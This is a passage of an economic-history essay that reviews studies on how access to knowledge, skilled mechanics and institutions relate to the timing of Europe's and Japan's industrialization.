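Letters let readers ask questions that a book couldn't answer, such as what a difficult passage meant or which other book to buy. In 1635 England opened its existing postal network to the public. Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy*, used this reform as a natural experiment. They collected about 56,000 letters by some 9,000 correspondents in England and Wales from 1570 to 1769, and compared the change in correspondence after 1635 where the reform made a difference with the change elsewhere.

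Cervellati and colleagues found that the reform led people to write substantially more letters, and that contact between scholars and professionals increased markedly. They also used a computer to sort the text of around 30,000 letters by topic, and found that letters about useful knowledge became more common. They found an effect on innovation in biographical records too.

These are only the letters that somebody kept, and people are more likely to keep letters from the famous. This would distort the result only if letter survival improved more after 1635 in the places that gained from the post, which could have happened if the post helped people there become famous. The evidence is still valuable because it concerns contact between thinkers and practitioners, which Mokyr's theory requires and counts of books can't show.

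The reform, though, came about a century before Koschnick's technical authors began to gain from borrowing scientific ideas. That exchange may have required correspondence, but scholars and practical men were evidently in touch long before their contact had much effect.

### How ideas moved among scholars

Knowledge also had to spread among scholars before they could pass it on to others. In *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio*, De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello (2026) compiled records of 88,792 scholars at about 200 universities and 150 academies of science. They linked any two who worked in broadly similar fields and belonged to the same institution for at least one year between 1084 and 1793. They then simulated how an idea would spread through these links if it behaved like an infection.

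The central number in the model is the probability that a contact passes the idea on. No record shows who told whom, so de la Croix and colleagues chose the value, 0.45, that best fits two visible results of new ideas. Botanic gardens were founded after Leonhart Fuchs promoted the direct observation of plants, and observatories were built after Regiomontanus reformed mathematical astronomy. If contacts are independent, a scholar with three colleagues who know an idea has an 83 percent chance of learning it (1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83).

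Cities with more simulated exposure to ideas built gardens and observatories sooner. A rich city could afford both more scholars and more gardens, so this pattern doesn't prove that ideas travelled along the network's links. The model is more useful for testing how easily the network could have failed. Most ideas still spread widely across Europe when de la Croix and colleagues removed whole countries, but removing the academies noticeably reduced their reach, especially for ideas from remote or war-damaged regions. Academies had members in many countries and kept ideas circulating when the Thirty Years' War closed universities.

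In most simulations, an idea reached the entire network of scholars within a couple of centuries. That is slow enough to account for part of the lag between knowledge and income, although the model leaves out books and most private letters, which must have made ideas travel faster. The model also covers only scholars, and an idea known to every professor in Europe could still be unknown to craftsmen such as dyers.

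### Societies that tried to reach the workshop

The economic societies of the eighteenth century were clubs for improving local farming and industry, and they set out to bring knowledge to people who could apply it. The first appeared in Edinburgh in 1723, Dublin in 1731 and London in 1754. *Flow of Ideas* (Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick, 2025) uses the locations of 3,300 members to study 15 German societies, which date from 1764 to 1800. Several of them began when rulers wanted to revive economies that the Seven Years' War had damaged.

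The societies tried to lower all three parts of the access cost. Their libraries let members consult books they didn't own, and in 1806 the Breslau society subscribed to scientific journals from London and Paris. Some societies translated foreign work into German, and the Potsdam society issued a cheap monthly paper meant for display in every parish. Others sent members instructions for new methods and asked them to report whether the methods worked. Hamburg's society ran free courses in drawing and mechanics, and 112 of the 222 students on its list in 1792 were carpenters. Fees kept the poor from joining the societies, so most members were officials, clergymen, merchants and other well-off people.

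To measure the effect, Cinnirella and colleagues divided Germany into squares about 15 kilometres wide and counted the members in each square and its valuable patents from 1877 to 1914. Doubling the density of members is associated with 21 percent more valuable patents and 16 percent more exhibitors at the Vienna World's Fair of 1873. Other economists have studied France in a similar way, using subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*.

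Members may have lived where industry was already promising, so Cinnirella and colleagues used distance from the town where each society met, since attending was harder for people who lived farther away. This raises the estimate to 25 percent. They argue that officials often chose these towns for reasons unrelated to trade or learning, and sometimes chose their home town.

About a century separates the members from the patents, so many other things could have influenced the patents. The evidence from Saxony is more convincing because the gap is shorter. After the Saxon society opened in 1764, areas with more members gained more new manufactories, mainly in textiles, for which the society had offered prizes. Areas whose members belonged to the same society also came to patent similar things, and sharing a society increased this similarity about as much as a railway connection did.

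Some of the benefit may have had little to do with access to existing knowledge. The societies also founded vocational schools, and Prussian cities in areas with more society members had more highly skilled mechanics in 1849, but not more of other artisans. Cinnirella and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of training from that of social contacts. The German results therefore suggest that libraries, prizes, schools and acquaintances helped in combination, but they don't show how much easier access would have achieved alone.

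### Japan's translations

Nineteenth-century Japan provides a sharper test because technical knowledge became easier to access there within a few decades. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and just 71 books were in Arabic.

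Japan started in a similar position. Around the 1850s a Japanese lord wanted to build a cotton mill and had an English book on spinning, but his adviser could read Dutch but not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill did not open until 1867, eleven years after the lord hired the adviser. Translating directly into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph, and translators had to agree on new ones. Government translators made these words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message".

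The Japanese government sponsored an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators had put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese by 1860, but 608 by 1900. Most of the translators of the 1870s and early 1880s worked for the state. Juhász and colleagues argue that private publishers would have produced too few translations, because a rival could paraphrase a finished translation and sell it without paying for the work.

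Manufacturing exports rose soon afterwards. In 1883 four fifths of Japan's exports were still primary products such as raw materials. The manufacturing share tripled over the next 13 years and then stayed at around 60 percent. No other economy in the study's sample had a comparable rise.

Juhász and colleagues also asked whether the industries with the most to learn grew fastest. They compared the wording of each industry's English technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. High similarity, as in textiles, suggests that British inventions were useful to the industry. Similarity was low for charcoal making, which had little to gain. In Japan, if an industry scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only after the surge in technical books. It was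 weaker in regions that used one of the four main technical languages and, on average, absent in other regions.

Japan was changing in other ways too, and the new government had reformed taxes, banks and schools by 1875. Exports did not respond at the time, which is evidence against most of these reforms being the cause. Schooling is harder to rule out because a child who started at six in 1875 would not have turned fifteen until 1884. But better schools alone would not obviously have favoured industries whose technology resembled that in British patents, unless those industries needed more educated workers.

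Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to technical knowledge may have been a "necessary (although not sufficient) condition" for industrialization to spread. Their evidence is a more direct test of necessity than the European record, because it compares places with and without the knowledge. But Japan is the only country in the comparison that codified this knowledge late, and we can't infer from its success alone what every country needed.

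### Do falling access costs match the takeoff?

The table lists the main changes in Europe, with the part of the access cost that each probably lowered most.

| Change | Date | Cost it mainly lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap printed books | 1450s–1500 | Obtaining |
| Public post in England | 1635 | Finding and understanding |
| Economic societies | 1723 onwards in Britain and Ireland, 1764 onwards in Germany | All three |
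| Faster growth of English technical titles | about 1750 | Understanding |
| Penny post in Britain | 1840 | Obtaining, by letter |

The largest measured fall in the price of access to knowledge came far too early to explain the takeoff in incomes. Books lost about two thirds of their price by 1500, but English productivity did not begin to rise for another century, and incomes took off two centuries after that. The public post came a generation after productivity had begun to rise, too late to have started that rise. Craftsmen gained technical books and societies in the decades before 1800, which fits the timing of the takeoff better. Even then, British postage was expensive, and it rose with distance until 1840, according to Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*.

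This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has measured the whole access cost over time, and because some part of it was falling in almost every period, one can find a reform to fit nearly any takeoff date. The German case also weakens the argument, because Germany's societies spread across many small states and reached carpenters as well as professors, yet Germany industrialized later than Britain. Cinnirella and colleagues do not claim to explain why Britain was first.

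Japan's experience suggests why the early fall in book prices had so little effect. Japanese exports surged about 13 years after the dictionary of 1871, but Japanese readers were gaining access to a century of working industrial methods. In 1500 nobody could have bought a manual for a cotton mill, because no cotton mill had been built. Easier access matters more when there is more useful knowledge to reach, so the same improvement in access could have had a small effect in 1500 and a large one after 1750. On this view, easier access helped to speed up growth once better techniques existed, but did not determine when growth sped up.

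Even a cheap, clear book in the reader's own language leaves out some of what a skilled worker knows. A master spinner can't describe every movement of his hands, and may not be aware of some of them. The large Japanese mills therefore set up their own schools to teach men spinning, using translated catalogues and instructions from the British machine maker Platt Brothers.

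## Whether a small skilled minority drove industrialization

A new technique can spread only as fast as people learn to use it. In 2009 Mokyr and Hans-Joachim Voth wrote that the Industrial Revolution depended on "the ingenuity and technical ability of a minority" rather than on the average worker. Economists call this minority's skills upper-tail human capital because they lie at the top end of the distribution of skill. If Mokyr and Voth are right, the lag between the growth of knowledge and the growth of incomes may largely be the time Europe took to develop enough people with these skills.

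Average schooling does not explain early growth well. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, point out that almost everyone in Scandinavia could read by 1800, yet the region fell behind, while Britain led with a poorly schooled workforce.

The term "upper-tail human capital" is often used for two different groups. Scholars and educated readers understood how nature works, or at least followed what others had discovered. Craftsmen such as clockmakers and toolmakers could make metal parts that fitted together. Scholars learned from books and lectures, while craftsmen learned from a master, so a country could have many scholars but few such craftsmen, as eighteenth-century France probably did.

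### *Encyclopédie* readers in French cities

Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* was an attempt to collect all human knowledge, and it illustrated many crafts and machines. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used its sales to estimate where people interested in science and technology lived. They chose the quarto edition of 1777–79, which cost a fifth as much as the first edition. One of its publishers, Joseph Duplain, secretly kept a list of subscriptions by city. The surviving list records 8,011 subscriptions, 7,081 of them in France.

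These buyers were educated and well off. A subscription cost 384 livres, about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages. In Besançon, the only city whose subscriber list survives, half of the 137 subscribers were clergy or nobles, and 17 percent were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. The subscriptions are therefore evidence about educated readers, some of whom ran businesses, and only indirectly about craftsmen.

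Squicciarini and Voigtländer matched the list to 193 French cities, of which 85 had subscribers. They used population growth as a sign of prosperity because nobody has good income figures for individual cities. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67 percent on average and the others by about 30 percent. Large cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, so the researchers adjusted for size and for advantages such as a port, a university or an early printing press. After these adjustments, a city with many subscribers for its size (at the 75th percentile of the cities that had any) ended up about 38 percent larger than an initially similar city with none.

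From 1700 to 1750, the link between subscribers and growth was close to zero. The contrast with the later period is less sharp than it looks, because the earlier period is only half as long. Doubling the early estimate to adjust for this still leaves it at only a tenth of the later one. But doubling also doubles the margin of error, and the likely ranges of the two estimates then overlap. Another test does support a change after 1750. When Squicciarini and Voigtländer tried 1600 and 1700 as the turning point instead, they no longer found a change.

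The next table compares the results for subscribers with those for literacy or schooling. Heights are a rough guide to living standards, since better-fed children grow taller.

| Outcome | Where there were more subscribers | Where more people could read or went to school |
|---|---|---|
| City growth, 1750–1850 | Faster | No faster |
| Soldiers' height before 1750 | No clear difference | Taller |
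| Soldiers' height, 1819–26 | Taller | Taller |
| Income per head, 1864 | Higher | Higher |
| Industrial wages, 1852 | Higher | Higher |
| Farm wages, 1852 | No clear difference | Higher |

Literate areas were better off before and after 1750, but their advantage did not grow. Squicciarini and Voigtländer infer that a better-educated workforce gets more out of any given technique, but that new techniques are adopted only if someone at the top knows about them and can judge them.

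The finding that literacy did not predict city growth is weaker than the finding that *Encyclopédie* subscriptions did. The literacy figures show how many men could sign their marriage certificate, averaged over a whole department, a district that might contain several cities and much countryside. A literate city in an illiterate department therefore appears less literate than it was, which makes any effect of literacy on city growth harder to detect. The Swiss firm that supplied the figures for total book sales recorded them by city, so they avoid this problem. Cities that bought more books also had more subscribers, but total sales did not predict growth either, which suggests that what people read mattered.

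### Knowledge or money

Anyone who could pay 384 livres for a set of books might also have had money to invest in a spinning mill. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that these cities had wealthy readers before 1750 too, and did not grow faster then. But there were few new machines to invest in before 1750, so wealth may have begun to matter at the same time as knowledge.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer's evidence from individual industries is better. They used a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–47, and used British patents to separate fast-changing industries from slow-changing ones. They treated a firm's wages as a sign of its productivity. In slow-changing industries, firms in districts with many subscribers paid 2 to 8 percent more than firms in districts with none. In fast-changing industries, firms in districts with many subscribers paid a further 10 to 14 percent. This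 extra gap remained when they compared industries within the same district, so the district's general wealth can't explain it.

The link was strong in textiles, which needed relatively little capital, and weaker in metals, which needed a lot. This also counts against money as the real cause, since the link should then have been strongest in industries that needed the most capital. Places with a high density of noble families, another sign of wealth, grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer still regard access to finance as the most likely additional cause, and think money and knowledge made each other more productive.

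The quarto edition came out nearly thirty years after 1750, so early industrial growth could have created the subscribers. One check uses the 22 cities that had founded a scientific society before 1750. These cities also grew faster after 1750, and the link between having a society and growth was much weaker before then.

They found a possible origin of this pattern in the Huguenots, the French Protestant minority. The law barred Huguenots from public office, and they often went into trade. Places with more Huguenots in 1670 had more subscribers a century later and grew faster after 1750. But the Huguenot share explains little of that growth beyond what the number of subscribers explains. This fits an explanation based on knowledge better than one based on religion, although Huguenot businessmen were often also rich.

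### Why an old elite began to matter

Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't claim that the *Encyclopédie* turned its readers into industrialists. They think that people interested in science had long been concentrated in much the same cities, and became valuable once techniques began to change fast. The idea comes from the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps. In a simple version of their model, a city closes a fraction φ of the gap between its own techniques and the best available ones each year, and φ is larger where more people understand new techniques. If the best techniques improve at a yearly rate g, the city's productivity eventually settles at this fraction of the best level:

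φ / (φ + g)

Suppose that each year one city closes 2 percent of the gap between its productivity and the level the best techniques allow, while a better-informed city closes 4 percent. If the best techniques improve by 0.1 percent a year, the two cities settle at 95 and 98 percent of the best level, a difference that would be hard to detect in early records. If the best techniques improve by 1.5 percent a year, the cities settle at 57 and 73 percent, and the better-informed city is over a quarter more productive.

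The same elite could therefore make almost no difference in 1700 and a large one in 1800. The model can explain which French cities kept up with new techniques, many of them British, but it assumes that techniques began to improve faster and doesn't explain why.

### Scholars and their fields

Subscribers mostly consumed knowledge, whereas Curtis and de la Croix (2026), in *Seeds of Knowledge*, studied people who produced it. They compiled records of 60,145 university teachers and academy members from 1000 to 1800 and compared the regions where these scholars were born with regional income in 1900. They used income in 1900 because earlier estimates cover too few regions. Scholars with more publications received more weight, but the weight rises slowly, so Martin Luther counts only as much as about a dozen minor theologians.

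Income per head in 1900 was on average 20.56 percent higher in regions whose scholarly output was larger by the equivalent of 1,000 scholars with one publication each. That is a large difference in output, about two standard deviations across regions. The estimate also includes differences between countries, and among regions of the same country the figure is about 14 percent.

To find out which fields mattered, Curtis and de la Croix used a computer to sort published scholars into ten groups by the subjects of their works. The table shows how much regional income in 1900 differed when a field's share of scholarly output was ten percentage points higher and the share of classics, the largest group, was ten points lower. The within-country figures for botany and law are calculated from their coefficients.

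| Field | All regions | Regions of the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Science (mathematics, astronomy, physics) | +15.6% | +12.9% |
| Botany | +8.9% | +6.7% |
| Theology centred on the Bible | +15.5% | No clear difference |
| Law | −8.2% | −4.2% |

The theology result probably reflects Protestant countries being richer, because it disappears in comparisons within countries. Science and botany were still associated with higher income in those comparisons, while medicine showed no clear link either within or across countries. However, a difference of ten percentage points is very large for science, which had only 661 of the 16,149 scholars in the sample. A one-point difference is associated with about 1.2 percent more income.

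Prosperous regions may have educated more scholars, so Curtis and de la Croix estimated the effect of scholars on income using the arrival of refugee scholars: Greeks escaping the Ottoman conquest, Catholics leaving England and Protestants leaving France. Most settled close to home, and the regions that received them went on to produce more scholars for at least two centuries. Estimates based on this increase give a larger effect on income than the simple comparison does. But Huguenot scholars often arrived with Huguenot craftsmen and merchants, who may have helped the local economy directly. Very few of the refugees were scientists or botanists, so this method can't show whether those fields raised income.

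Income was most closely related to where scholars were born, and much less to where they worked. If professors had raised income by advising local manufacturers, one would expect their place of work to matter more. Curtis and de la Croix suggest that successful scholars inspired later generations in their home region to study. A region's income had little or no link to scholars who were born there but had weak ties to it, such as those who moved away. This counts against the view that rich regions produced both scholars and later growth, because such regions would also have produced the scholars who left.

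Even if this account is correct, it explains little about the first decades of industrialization, because income in 1900 includes gains from late nineteenth-century industries, which used science far more directly than the early cotton mills had.

### Mechanics in English counties

A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, think the jenny was an exception among the new machines. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which came soon after, had metal rollers, spindles and gears that had to mesh precisely. Insurers called a mill's machinery its "clockmaker's work", and in 1799 they valued it at £950 in one textile mill, compared with £350 for the wheels and shafts that supplied its power. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clock and instrument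 makers.

France had gifted inventors but fewer people than Britain who could develop their machines. Around 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder, which cuts metal far more accurately than a tool held by hand. Henry Maudslay built one in England about forty years later. Such lathes became vital to British industry, but nobody in France developed Vaucanson's design further.

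Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England to test whether skills of this kind mattered more generally. They measured industrialization by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. To measure skills, they identified the mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census and grouped them by county of birth. Most would have started their apprenticeships around the late 1790s.

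Mechanical skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained about 70 percent of the variation in textile employment between counties. A county with 10 percent more skilled men had a textile share about 21 percent larger, while a county with 10 percent higher initial wages had a share about 44 percent smaller. Literacy, the number of local banks and distance from coal explained none of the variation. Mechanical skills and low wages explained little in slow-changing trades such as shoemaking and woodworking, as one would expect if the skills mattered for new machinery in particular. The published version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), reaches the same general conclusions.

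Expensive labour gives employers a reason to buy machines, but Kelly and colleagues argue that low wages mattered as a sign of poor soil. As roads and waterways improved, districts with poor soil bought more food from elsewhere and specialized in manufacturing. Much of this work, such as nail making, taught people little. But in watchmaking, toolmaking and iron founding, rising earnings encouraged parents to pay for good apprenticeships, and the resulting skills could later be applied to textile machines.

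With this shift from south to north, real wages rose in the industrial counties and fell in the agricultural ones, much as Crafts and Mills found for Lancashire and Dorset. Kelly and colleagues therefore call the apparent stagnation of British living standards a statistical artefact. This seems too strong to us because the losses in the south were real, but the flat national average does hide rapid growth in the counties where the mechanics were.

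### Did machines create the mechanics?

By the late 1790s Lancashire already had many cotton mills, which may have attracted boys into mechanical trades. The 1851 census adds to this problem because it records men's occupations in that year, not the trades they first learned. A Lancashire blacksmith who went to work for a mill in 1810 might be listed as a mechanic, while a Dorset blacksmith with the same training would still be listed as a blacksmith.

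Kelly and colleagues therefore used a measure from before there were any mills, so the mills can't have influenced it. This was the fee for becoming an apprentice watchmaker in the mid-eighteenth century, which they expected to be lower where skilled metalworkers were already common. The fees predicted the later supply of mechanics well, and using them to estimate the effect of skills on textile employment hardly changed the result. The sample has only 41 counties, though, so some other feature of the north associated with low fees could still account for part of the effect.

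O'Rourke and colleagues' model implies that early factories reduced the need for skilled workers. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, nobody had formally tested this before De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800. Counties with more engines had a smaller share of unskilled workers and a larger share of highly skilled mechanics. To isolate the effect of the engines, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, since engines were cheaper to run near coal.

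Kelly and colleagues' account of coal raises an objection to the use of coal-bearing rock. They argue that coal mattered before steam because it provided cheap heat for working metal, which over centuries gave Britain an unusual range of metal trades. If so, coal-bearing rock would have led to more mechanics even without steam engines, and comparing counties by their rock overstates the engines' effect.

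The most plausible reading is still that skill and industrial growth influenced each other. Kelly and colleagues themselves describe how the textile industry made Manchester the world centre of machine-tool development in the 1820s. The watchmaking fees are good evidence that some of the skill came first, but we can't work out how much from a count of mechanics from 1800 or later.

### Inventors without scientific training

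The evidence on English mechanics doesn't show that they needed scholars. The economic historian Zorina Khan finds that most British inventors lacked scientific training. Curtis and de la Croix, citing Walker Hanlon's work, say that academies may have helped the engineers of the Industrial Revolution, but that these engineers were generally not members in the eighteenth century. In coal mining, practical men such as William Smith greatly improved the search for deposits, while the gentlemen of the Geological Society took little interest in finding coal.

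Craftsmen without formal training could still have contact with science. According to Squicciarini and Voigtländer, more than half of the 759 skilled British mechanics and engineers in a sample that Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected belonged to a scientific society or published on their inventions. The sample must favour such people, because a mechanic who did neither was less likely to leave a record. It shows that many leading craftsmen followed science, but doesn't establish whether a typical good toolmaker did.

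Science may also have helped craftsmen without teaching them any theory. *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) credits much of Britain's success to its many makers of navigation and surveying instruments, and to the closely related trade of watchmaking. Navigators needed astronomy, surveyors needed geometry, and both needed accurate brass instruments. Their demand kept precision workers in business, and these workers could later cut gears for spinning frames.

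In France, educated entrepreneurs made up for the shortage of craftsmen by bringing them from England. More than 10,000 English artisans worked there in the early nineteenth century. The Risler brothers, who founded the first machine-building firm in southern Alsace, hired the engineer Job Dixon from Manchester, and their workshop then trained French engineers. The Rislers knew which machines they wanted but needed someone like Dixon to build them. The French results for subscribers may therefore partly reflect the work of craftsmen whom the subscribers attracted.

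### How long such people took to form

These studies mainly compare places, so none measures how the number of skilled people in Europe grew from 1450 to 1800. They do suggest that a shortage of scholars did not cause the lag. All ten fields that Curtis and de la Croix identified had scholars before 1200, and the share of scholars in science did not surge during the Scientific Revolution. French cities also had scientific societies before 1750, but these did little to speed the cities' growth. If scholars did little to raise incomes in those centuries, it is more likely because their knowledge was not yet much use in production.

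A shortage of mechanics is a more plausible explanation for the delay. Skilled metalworking had been concentrated around Birmingham, Liverpool and Sheffield since the late sixteenth century, and it took about two more centuries to produce the workforce that built the first textile machines. But England had highly skilled wrights, the craftsmen who built and maintained watermills, much earlier. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that the availability of these wrights helped determine where English industry was located from the late thirteenth century onwards. Their skills kept industry in the same places for some five hundred years without setting off fast growth.

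Training time alone can't explain such a long delay. If each master trains two apprentices who become masters, and a generation lasts thirty years, the number of masters doubles every thirty years and grows about tenfold in a century. If the number grew more slowly, there was probably too little work for more masters, or something kept young people out of the trade. Kelly and colleagues stress that England had a growing middle class that bought watches and fine metal goods, and that its guilds were by then too weak to stop masters from taking on more apprentices.

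## Whether institutions were the missing ingredient

A skilled mechanic with a good idea still needed permission to use it, money to build it and some hope of keeping the profit. All three depended partly on institutions, meaning a society's rules and the bodies that make and enforce them, such as courts, guilds and parliaments. If Europe's institutions did not provide all three until the eighteenth century, knowledge could have built up for a long time without raising output.

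There is fairly good evidence that institutions affect invention. It is much harder to show that they explain why knowledge grew long before incomes did, because England's best-known reforms came after its growth had begun, and the Dutch had similar institutions earlier but no takeoff.

### How rules could stop an invention

Suppose an inventor goes ahead only if he expects to cover his costs. His condition is

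p × s × G > C × (1 + r)^t

Here G is the total gain from the invention, p is the chance that the authorities let him use it, and s is the share of the gain he can keep. C is the cost of developing it, r is the interest rate, and t is the number of years before it pays.

An inventor can expect £400 from an invention worth £1,000 if he has an 80 percent chance of being allowed to use it and can keep half the gain. Developing it costs £300, which he would have to borrow for five years. At 3 percent interest he would repay £348, so he goes ahead. At 14 percent he would repay £578, so he gives up. The British government paid 14 percent on a loan in 1693 and 3 percent in 1731.

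A low p or s, or a high r, can stop the invention even if everything else is favourable. But good rules achieve little if nobody knows how to make anything worth protecting, because G is then close to zero.

| Institution | How it could block invention | How it could release invention |
|---|---|---|
| Property law | A ruler could seize a profitable workshop | Owners could expect to keep what they built |
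| Patents | A patent holder could stop others from improving his design | An inventor could charge for his idea before rivals copied it |
| Guilds | Members could ban machines and keep out newcomers | Limits on guild powers let outsiders try new methods |
| Parliaments | Established trades could lobby for laws against new methods | Members could restrain the king and overrule local objections |
| Land and labour markets | Farmers could not buy land, and serfs could not leave it | Land could pass to better farmers, and workers could move to new industries |

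German guilds provide examples. Donges, Meier and Silva (2021), in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, describe how several cities, including Cologne and Frankfurt, held back the use of engine looms for silk ribbon in the seventeenth century. Guilds did not usually control factories, but a factory owner needed a licence from the ruler. In the mid-nineteenth century, officials refused to license a cotton-spinning mill in Urach, Württemberg, to protect the local weavers' guild.

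A guild's ban applied only in its own territory, so the economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente argued in 2020 that competition between cities weakened guild resistance. Suppose a new loom cuts the cost of a ribbon from 10 pence to 7. If tolls and carriage from a nearby town that uses the loom add 4 pence, its ribbon costs 11 pence, and local weavers can ban the loom and keep their customers. If tolls and carriage fall to 2 pence, the imported ribbon costs 9 pence, and the ban no longer protects the weavers' income. Better roads could thus bring an invention into use without new knowledge or a change in the law. But some of Germany's many rival towns still held back the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century, so competition between towns can't always have been enough to overcome resistance.

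### The Glorious Revolution and government borrowing

The best-known case for institutions concerns the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, in which Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange and greatly limited the Crown's power. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the revolution allowed English governments to make promises people could believe.

A king who could change the rules at will had trouble borrowing, because lenders knew he might not repay. Wanting to borrow again gave him some reason to keep his word, but in wartime he might care more about surviving the year than about his future credit. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for several years and waited until 1628 for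 their money.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and judges became politically independent. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 percent of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 percent. Yet interest rates on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. That much new borrowing would normally raise rates, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much safer.

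This is strong evidence about public credit, but the government spent the money on a war with France, not on workshops. To show that private borrowers also benefited, North and Weingast note that private interest rates roughly followed public ones. Trading in one class of securities grew from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s, and London had about 25 banks by the 1720s. But North and Weingast found almost no data on private rates before 1688, and they acknowledge that records of general economic activity are too sparse for a major test of their thesis. Banks became common outside London only after 1750, although traders in the north-west, where the cotton industry later grew, already widely used written promises to pay.

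Critics doubt that 1688 changed property rights very much. Hodgson, in *1688 and all that*, objects that property in England was already relatively secure. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts North and Weingast's view that the settlement was a deliberate redesign with Friedrich Hayek's view that it mostly summed up earlier changes. If Hayek was right, institutions may still have caused English growth, but they would have done so gradually, without a turning point in 1688.

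### Merchants and kings in Atlantic Europe

In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson try to explain why some countries acquired better institutions than others. They compare five countries that traded across the Atlantic (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) with the rest of Western Europe. They count colonialism, slavery and the sea trade with Asia as part of Atlantic trade.

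| Average, weighted by population | Atlantic traders | Rest of Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Share living in towns, 1500 | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Share living in towns, 1850 | 24.5% | 17% |
| GDP per head, 1500 (1990 dollars) | 721 | 851 |
| GDP per head, 1820 (1990 dollars) | 1,322 | 1,095 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1500 (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1800 (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.00 | 1.90 |

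The direct profits from this trade were too small to explain the difference. Trade in goods with the rest of the world came to less than 4 percent of Western Europe's national income before 1800. But the profits went to few people and were large compared with the cost of a seventeenth-century army. English merchants, privateers and planters made perhaps £200,000 a year from 1601 to 1650, when a soldier cost about £20 a year at the same prices. A year's profits could therefore have paid for 10,000 soldiers. Most merchants supported Parliament in the English Civil War, when the armies had between 10,000 and 20,000 men on each side.

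In Spain and Portugal the Crown controlled overseas trade and took much of the profit, so trade strengthened the king instead of his opponents. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predict that Atlantic trade helped most where rulers were already somewhat limited in 1400 and 1500. They estimate that between 1500 and 1800 the share of people living in towns grew by 15.7 percentage points more in an Atlantic trader that started with a score of 3 for limits on the ruler, such as the Netherlands, than in one that started with a score of 1. Such limits did not help much without Atlantic trade, as in Venice and Genoa, which had them but gained little.

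The test is well designed but includes only five Atlantic traders. The result largely amounts to Britain and the Netherlands doing better than France, Spain and Portugal, and these two groups differed in many other ways. Acemoglu and colleagues also assigned most of the early scores themselves from a historical encyclopedia. They think the general pattern is uncontroversial, but anyone scoring seventeenth-century England already knows how its history turned out, which could bias the score. The institutions were also far from fair, since the merchants they protected against the king included slave traders.

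### English growth came before the reforms

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of the rise in English productivity to around 1600. That was four decades before the Civil War and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution, so neither can have started it. Atlantic profits were also too small at the time to have changed English politics. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, they were negligible before 1575 and averaged about £40,000 a year for the rest of the century.

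There is little sign of a quick effect after 1688 either. Income per head began to grow rapidly in the 1650s, but most of that growth came before the Revolution, and growth was much slower in the half-century after it. If the English economy had lacked only secure property and cheaper credit, we would expect growth to have sped up after 1688.

A defender of the thesis can reply that institutions explain why growth later accelerated, not why it began. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the seventeenth-century reforms may have mattered for later growth. Under the inventor's condition, low interest rates and secure property matter little while G is small, and much more once there are spinning mills and steam engines to invest in, so the reforms of 1688 could have had little effect in 1700 and a large one in 1800.

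It is plausible that institutions were the missing ingredient, but the dates do little to support this. Productivity growth sped up around 1810, some 120 years after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. If we allow for such a long delay, we could make the same argument for anything else Britain already had in 1700, including coal mines and watchmakers. The case for institutions needs evidence that investors after 1760 relied on particular rules and would have built less without them.

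Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that growth may have originated in earlier changes, including the decline of feudalism and the rise of the yeomen, farmers who worked their own land. Both concern who could own and use land. Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries in the 1530s offers a way to test whether this mattered for growth.

### Selling the monasteries' land

Monasteries rarely sold their land, but after Henry VIII seized their estates, much of it came on to the market. This land was also relatively free of customary tenures, the inherited feudal arrangements that fixed who could farm a piece of land and on what terms. A buyer could therefore reorganize a former monastic farm more easily than most other land.

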